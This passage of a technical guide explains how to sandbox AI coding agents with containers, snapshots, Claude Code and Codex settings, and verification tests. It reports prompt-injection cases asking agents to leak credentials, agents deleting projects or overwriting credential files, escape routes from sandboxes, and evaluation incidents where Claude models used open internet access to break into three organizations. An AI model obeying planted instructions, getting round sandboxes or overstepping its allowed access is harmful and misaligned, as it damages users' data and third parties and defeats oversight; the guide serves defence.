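| the state of the random number generator | two copies create the same encryption key or request identifier |
| the machine ID and host name | logs mix up the actions of different machines |
| the SSH host key, which proves a server's identity | one copy can impersonate another |
| a session token | a service can't tell the copies apart, and revoking the token stops all of them |

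The first row follows from how computers generate random numbers. A computer calculates them from a stored internal state, which starts from a value called a seed. Two VMs with the same state in memory can produce the same sequence of "random" numbers. For example, if a Python session has already loaded the `random` module when the operator takes a snapshot, the next call to `random.random()` normally returns the same number in two VMs restored from that snapshot. Two test runs meant to sample different cases may then sample the same ones.

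Shared random numbers can also give two different payments the same identifier. This is the opposite of the $500 error, where the bank paid twice because one payment had two identifiers. If the two payments are for the same amount and payee, the service treats the second as a repeat and doesn't pay it. If the details differ, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rules rejects the second request.

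Recent versions of Linux can detect that a VM has started from a snapshot if the hypervisor supplies a VM generation ID, a value that changes each time this happens. The kernel then adds new randomness to its own random number generator, though there may be a brief delay. It doesn't reset generators inside programs, such as the one in Python's `random` module.

It's safest to take a shared snapshot before any program has created keys or logged in to a service. When each copy starts, the host should give it a new machine ID, host name, SSH host key and session token before the agent runs its first command. Programs that keep their own random state need a new seed or a restart. Rolling back a single VM requires the same care with random numbers, because the restored machine may otherwise reuse values from the abandoned session.

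## A complete configuration, its exceptions and its tests

Most of the limits described so far fit into a single container command. Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug in a Python project and run its tests. The harness runs on the host and starts a new container for each shell command. The agent works on a separate copy of the project in `/work/app`, a Btrfs subvolume owned by user ID 2000. The image includes the test tools and the project's dependencies, so the agent has nothing to download.

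For the agent's 41st command, the harness would run:

```
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /work/app /snapshots/app-41 && \
docker run --rm --name app-41 \
  --user 2000:2000 \
  --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=1g \
  --mount type=bind,src=/work/app,dst=/app \
  --mount type=bind,src=/work/app/.git,dst=/app/.git,readonly \
  --network none \
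  --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g \
  --pids-limit 512 --cpus 2 \
  --env HOME=/tmp --workdir /app \
  agent-image bash -c 'python3 -m pytest'
```

| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `btrfs subvolume snapshot -r` | saves the project in a place the container can't reach |
| `&&` | runs the agent's command only if the snapshot succeeded |
| `--rm` | deletes the container when the command ends |
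| `--name` | lets the harness stop a slow command with `docker kill app-41` |
| `--user` | runs the command as a non-root user |
| `--cap-drop=ALL` | removes every capability |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | stops `sudo` and similar programs from granting root |
| `--read-only` | protects the system files in the image |
| `--tmpfs` | provides a temporary directory of up to 1 GB |
| first `--mount` | makes the project writable |
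| second `--mount` | keeps the Git history and hooks read-only |
| `--network none` | leaves only the private loopback interface |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap` | allow 4 GB of memory and no swap space |
| `--pids-limit`, `--cpus` | allow 512 processes and two processor cores |
| `--env HOME=/tmp` | gives programs a home directory that disappears with the container |
| `--workdir` | starts the command in the project |

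The `exec` option is there because Docker normally blocks programs from running in a tmpfs, and some test tools build a program there and then run it. Files in `/tmp` also count towards the 4 GB of memory.

Starting a container for each command adds a fraction of a second, but it means no process is running when the harness takes or restores a snapshot, so the snapshot only needs to include files. If the agent needs a test server to stay up between commands, the harness can keep one container running instead, but must stop it before restoring any files.

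To undo the command, the harness sets the damaged project aside and makes a writable copy of the snapshot:

```
mv /work/app /work/app-damaged
btrfs subvolume snapshot /snapshots/app-41 /work/app
```

The container doesn't restrict the harness's built-in file tools, which run on the host. The operator should turn them off or have the harness run them in the same container. At the end of the task, the developer reviews the changes as a patch and never opens the agent's copy of the project in an editor.

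### Four failures

The table shows how this configuration handles four common failures.

| Failure | What stops it | What limits it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the wrong files | the read-only root, for system files | the mounts, which leave only the project and `/tmp` writable | the snapshot |
| A dependency steals keys and plants code | the lack of keys and network access | the non-root user and the resource limits | the snapshot, for the planted code |
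| A file tells the agent to send out a key | the lack of keys and network access | nothing further | nothing; a leaked key has to be revoked |
| A command changes a startup file | the read-only root, and the absence of the developer's home directory | the temporary home directory | the snapshot, for files in the project |

**Mistaken deletion.** In the earlier case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", and the shell deleted the user's home directory instead. In this configuration, the same command would only empty `/tmp`. No limit stops the agent from deleting `/app/src`, because fixing a bug requires write access to the source code. Git could restore the last commit, but the snapshot also contains the agent's edits since that commit.

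**A malicious dependency.** The build script in the `cargo build` example looked for an SSH key and changed a startup file. In this container it would find neither the key nor the file. It also couldn't give its author a live connection to the machine, which NVIDIA's red team calls the most direct threat of network access. But the script can still change the project's code and tests, which the developer may run later. If nobody notices in time to restore a snapshot, the patch review is the last chance to catch the change. The configuration also doesn't protect against a flaw in the host's kernel. If gVisor is installed, the operator can add `--runtime=runsc` to run the container in it when the code is unfamiliar.

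*Secure agent setup*, the open-source Apache Magpie project's guide to running agents, covers a planted instruction in a security report that asks the agent to paste the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` "for context". The attack fails because the container doesn't contain that file. Turning off the network wouldn't be enough, because the key would still leak if the harness posted the agent's reply as a public comment. A key in the project's own `.env` file would still be exposed, so the developer should leave that file out of the agent's copy or put test values in it.

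A command can write a startup file to `/tmp/.bashrc`, but that file disappears when the command ends, and the developer's own `.bashrc` isn't in the container. The agent can still add an editor task to `/app/.vscode` or an instruction to `/app/CLAUDE.md`. Either can affect later sessions, as a startup file would, and lasts until the harness restores a snapshot or a reviewer rejects it.

### Sandboxes that don't fit the work

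A configuration like this helps only while people keep using it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports and found 41 in which a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to the problem. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor. The harness then prompted users to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts they turned the sandbox off. Other sandboxes were too permissive, so agents deleted project files or leaked credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox.

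Fixed policies contributed to 130 reports, which may include some of the 41. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write anywhere in the project, and agents used that access to overwrite credential files, change the editor's security settings and discard uncommitted work. Strict policies caused harm indirectly. For example, one Cursor user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

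The Cursor case shows why an exception should be narrow and temporary. The user needed to allow the deletion of some duplicates, but the product's setting allowed deletion in general and stayed in effect.

Developers can often fix the command instead of loosening the sandbox. For example, the JavaScript test runner Jest can hang in Claude Code's sandbox because it relies on watchman, a program that monitors files for changes. Anthropic recommends running `jest --no-watchman`, which lets the tests run inside the sandbox. Before handing over a task, the developer should run the project's tests in the sandbox by hand. If they fail there, the agent will fail too, and it may spend its time looking for a way around the limits.

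### Three ways to lose the sandbox

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses. The sandboxes in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot were off by default, and the user had to turn them on. Codex and Cursor had their sandboxes on by default but could fall back to running a command outside them. OpenCode had no sandbox.

An optional sandbox is easy to leave off by accident. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox from the `/sandbox` panel enables it only for the current project. The next project starts without it unless the user has set `sandbox.enabled` to true in `~/.claude/settings.json`.

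A missing component can also leave Claude Code running commands without its sandbox. On Linux, however, the sandbox can start without the seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. Users may have to install this optional filter separately, and the `/sandbox` panel shows whether it is present.

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap if it is available and a bundled helper otherwise. The helper needs unprivileged user namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts this restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic's documentation provides a narrower AppArmor profile for bubblewrap, which is the better choice for Codex users too.

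The third way is an offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the model can request this by adding the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, and the user's ordinary permission rules then apply. Codex makes a similar request. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex their eleven projects with hidden damage, its sandbox blocked each command, and Codex then prompted the user to let it run outside. The prompt showed the command but not the files it would delete, so the user had no better basis for a decision than before.

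The table gives the settings that close these gaps, according to documentation from May and June 2026.

| How the sandbox is lost | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves it off or turns it off | `sandbox.enabled` set to true | on by default; `allowed_sandbox_modes` can rule out full access |
| A component is missing | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` set to true | install the distribution's bubblewrap package and don't ignore the startup warning |
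| A blocked command runs again outside | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false | `approval_policy` set to `never`, with `sandbox_mode` set to `workspace-write` |

The two Codex settings in the last row have to be used together. With `workspace-write`, `never` means that a blocked command stays blocked, because Codex doesn't ask for an exception. But with `danger-full-access`, it lets the agent do anything the user can, without asking.

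These settings don't cover everything a session can do. Credentials in environment variables still reach Claude Code's shell commands. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes those for Anthropic and cloud providers, but probably not a company database password. If the user lets Claude control the screen, it works on the real desktop, outside the sandbox.

### Exceptions and managed settings

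Some tools don't work in a sandbox at all, so both products let users exempt particular commands. Claude Code has a list called `excludedCommands`. Codex has rules that match the beginning of a command. In the configuration for its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex run these outside the sandbox without approval:

```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
prefix_rule(
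  pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
```

The rules let the agent read pull requests through GitHub's command-line tool and read a server cluster's state through `kubectl`, which manages programs on the cluster. They don't let it change anything through either tool. However, `kubectl get` can also read stored secrets if the user's account has permission, so an operator should check that account's permissions before copying the `kubectl` rule.

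When a tool only needs to write to one directory, Anthropic recommends allowing writes to that directory instead of exempting the tool. Its example makes `~/.kube` writable for `kubectl`. This is narrower but still carries some risk, because the configuration file in `~/.kube` can name a program for `kubectl` to run when it logs in. A sandboxed command could change that entry, and the developer would run the new program the next time they used `kubectl` in an ordinary terminal. Giving the agent a separate configuration file inside the sandbox would be safer.

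A company can set the limits for all its developers with managed settings. For Claude Code, an administrator could distribute this file:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.aws", "~/.ssh"]
    }
  }
}
```

Developers can't override the three true-or-false values, but Claude Code combines list entries from the company, the user and the project, so a developer could add an `allowRead` entry for `~/.ssh`. Setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` to true prevents this, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for network destinations. In June 2026 `excludedCommands` had no equivalent setting, so a developer could still exempt more commands.

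`failIfUnavailable` also prevents Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. Companies with Windows computers have to run Claude Code in WSL2 (Windows' built-in Linux environment) or in a container, or leave those computers out of the policy.

For Codex, the administrator puts fixed limits in a file called `requirements.toml`:

```
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
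```

Users can still choose either of these two modes, but not full access. OpenAI distributes different versions to different teams, so it can try a stricter policy on a few people first. This is a sensible way to avoid the mismatches in the 41 reports.

OpenAI's staff also use a second model to review requests to leave the sandbox. It approves requests it rates as low-risk, and some high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorized them. This reduces interruptions, but OpenAI doesn't give an error rate. Anthropic's comparable reviewer misses some overreaching actions, so it's safer to let such a model approve only actions whose effects could be undone by restoring a snapshot.

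### Changing permissions during a session

The permissions an agent needs often become clear only once it has started. In Codex's command-line version, a user can type `/permissions` to switch modes during a session. However, the user may switch to full access for one command and forget to switch back.

In the container configuration above, each command gets its own container, so the harness can grant an exception for a single command. For example, if the agent needs a folder of test data, the harness asks the developer and then adds one more read-only mount to the next `docker run`, and the exception ends when that container exits.

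YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, can change permissions while a command is running. When the command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the type of access and the program's name. The user can allow or deny that access once, or make a rule for the path. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

Each rule gives a file or directory one of five settings:

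| Setting | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| allow | yes | yes |
| write-ask | yes | after the user agrees |
| read-only | yes | no |
| ask | after the user agrees | after the user agrees |
| deny | no | no |

In YoloFS, a rule for a directory applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. So a user can set the home directory to "ask", a folder of shared libraries to "read-only" and `~/.ssh` to "deny". Only the user can change the rules, and changes take effect at the next access. YoloFS also reports blocked accesses to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to guess why a command failed.

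YoloFS keeps these rules for later sessions in the same project. This avoids repeated questions, but a permission granted for one task then applies to the next. The user should remove rules that the new task doesn't need. YoloFS controls only files, so the operator has to limit network access separately.

### Fewer interruptions

The available evidence suggests that strict limits reduce permission prompts, although developers may expect more of them. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

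Much of this reduction follows from the design, because in the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode Claude Code doesn't ask about commands that can run inside the sandbox. The figure therefore indicates how much of the work fits within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic didn't say how many people or tasks the figure covers. A team whose projects need many outside services would probably see a smaller reduction. In "regular permissions" mode, Claude Code applies the same limits but still asks, so this mode is unlikely to bring the same benefit.

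In a more detailed test, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 small tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were in the project, some were outside it, and some were behind symbolic links. A program played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The table shows how many times per task, on average, the agent had to wait for the user.

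| Location of the file | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Behind a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All 112 tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

All three completed at least 98% of the tasks. Nearly all of YoloFS's advantage over Claude Code comes from work inside the project, where YoloFS lets the agent make any change because the user can still reject it at the end. Outside the project, YoloFS prompted the user almost as often as Claude Code did.

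Codex needed no more prompts than YoloFS, although it uses an ordinary sandbox, so a developer can get fewer prompts without a special filesystem. Codex tried each command inside the sandbox and prompted the user only if the command failed, which nearly doubled the number of tool calls. The advantage of YoloFS is that each prompt covers one path, while a Codex prompt covers running a whole command outside the sandbox. The longest such command in the test had 330 characters.

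The test has important limits. The figures for Claude Code appear to come from its default mode, without the sandbox, so they don't show whether YoloFS would improve on that sandbox. Real tasks involve many operations. The researchers were also testing their own system. Because the simulated user approved everything, the test can't show whether people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts.

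### Testing the limits before use

A configuration file shows what the operator intended, which may differ from what the system enforces. The operator should therefore attempt a few harmless actions that ought to fail. For the container above, the harness can run these commands with the same options in place of `pytest`:

| Command | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `id` | user 2000, group 2000 and no other groups |
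| `grep Cap /proc/self/status` | only zeros |
| `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status` | 1 |
| `touch /etc/probe` | "Read-only file system" |
| `touch /app/.git/probe` | "Read-only file system" |
| `touch /app/probe` | success |
| `ls /home/ana` | "No such file or directory" |
| `env` | no keys or tokens |
| `python3 -c 'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'` | "Network is unreachable" |
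| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | 4294967296 |
| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max` | 512 |

The exact error matters because a command can fail for the wrong reason. If `touch /etc/probe` reports "Permission denied", only the file's ownership is protecting it, and the read-only mount is missing. A connection test that uses `curl` fails if the image doesn't include `curl`, even when network access is unrestricted. Running the same test on the host, where it should succeed, rules out this kind of mistake.

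The connection test uses a numerical address because a test with a domain name would also fail if only name lookup were blocked. The last two commands read the limits instead of trying to exceed them, because a script that starts thousands of processes could freeze the host if the limit didn't work.

The operator should also test the snapshot by changing a file, deleting another and restoring both. If a harness has several kinds of tools, each kind needs its own test. In Claude Code, the operator should repeat the earlier test with a harmless file in a denied directory, using the built-in file tool and any local MCP server.

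These tests take a few seconds, so the harness can run them at the start of every session and stop if any result is unexpected. At a minimum, the operator should repeat them after any change to the image, mounts, harness, container software or kernel.

Skipping such tests can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that evaluation machines believed to be sealed had live internet access, which Claude models used to break into three organizations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about the open connection until a review months after the earliest incident. The company says that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Attempting a single connection from each machine might have been enough to detect it.

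In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access except a connection to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. It also wants a monitor that can stop a run in real time. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models' behavior, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Testing the network would have removed the opportunity for harm but not that willingness.

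The prompts in those evaluations stated that there was no internet access. This false claim may have led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends giving an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment. Operators of coding agents can follow the same advice, since an instruction still makes sense if a limit turns out to be missing.

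### Rating the strength of each limit

A test shows that a limit works against an ordinary attempt, but not how hard it would be to get around. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a scale for this:

| Score | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | nothing enforces the limit | an ordinary network connection |
| 1 | Cooperative | the program can ignore the limit | a proxy that programs use only if they read an environment variable |
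| 2 | Software-enforced | a separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | a proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | the kernel enforces the limit, and the program can't undo it | a seccomp filter |
| 4 | Structural | the thing to protect or misuse isn't there | a sandbox without a network device |

The taxonomy applies the scale to seven layers of a sandbox. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to the scoring, gives values for common mechanisms. By those values, the container configuration would score roughly as follows:

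| Layer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | 3 | namespaces and Docker's seccomp filter |
| Resource limits | 3 | cgroups |
| Files | 3 | the container contains only the project and the image |
| Network | 3 | no outside network, but the host's kernel maintains the boundary |
| Credentials | 4 | no keys in the container |
| Control over particular actions | none | the agent may run any command |
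| Logs | 2 | if the harness records every command |

The guide gives a 4 to a sandbox with no network device, but it says a limit can't be stronger than the isolation it depends on. A program that escaped from this container could use the host's network, so 3 is the fairer score. In a microVM, isolation, files and network could all score 4.

The guide also caps a limit's strength at 1 if the sandbox has an escape hatch. By default, Claude Code offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox, which seems to be an escape hatch, yet georgebuilds gives it a 3 for isolation, files and network. Those scores make sense only if `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false. A buyer comparing products therefore needs to know which settings each score is based on.

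TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and notes that nearly all its scores come from product documentation, not hands-on tests. The project supplies a test program that operators can run in their own sandboxes. The article also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails. A sandbox that takes a snapshot before every command therefore gets the same score as one that cannot restore a deleted file.
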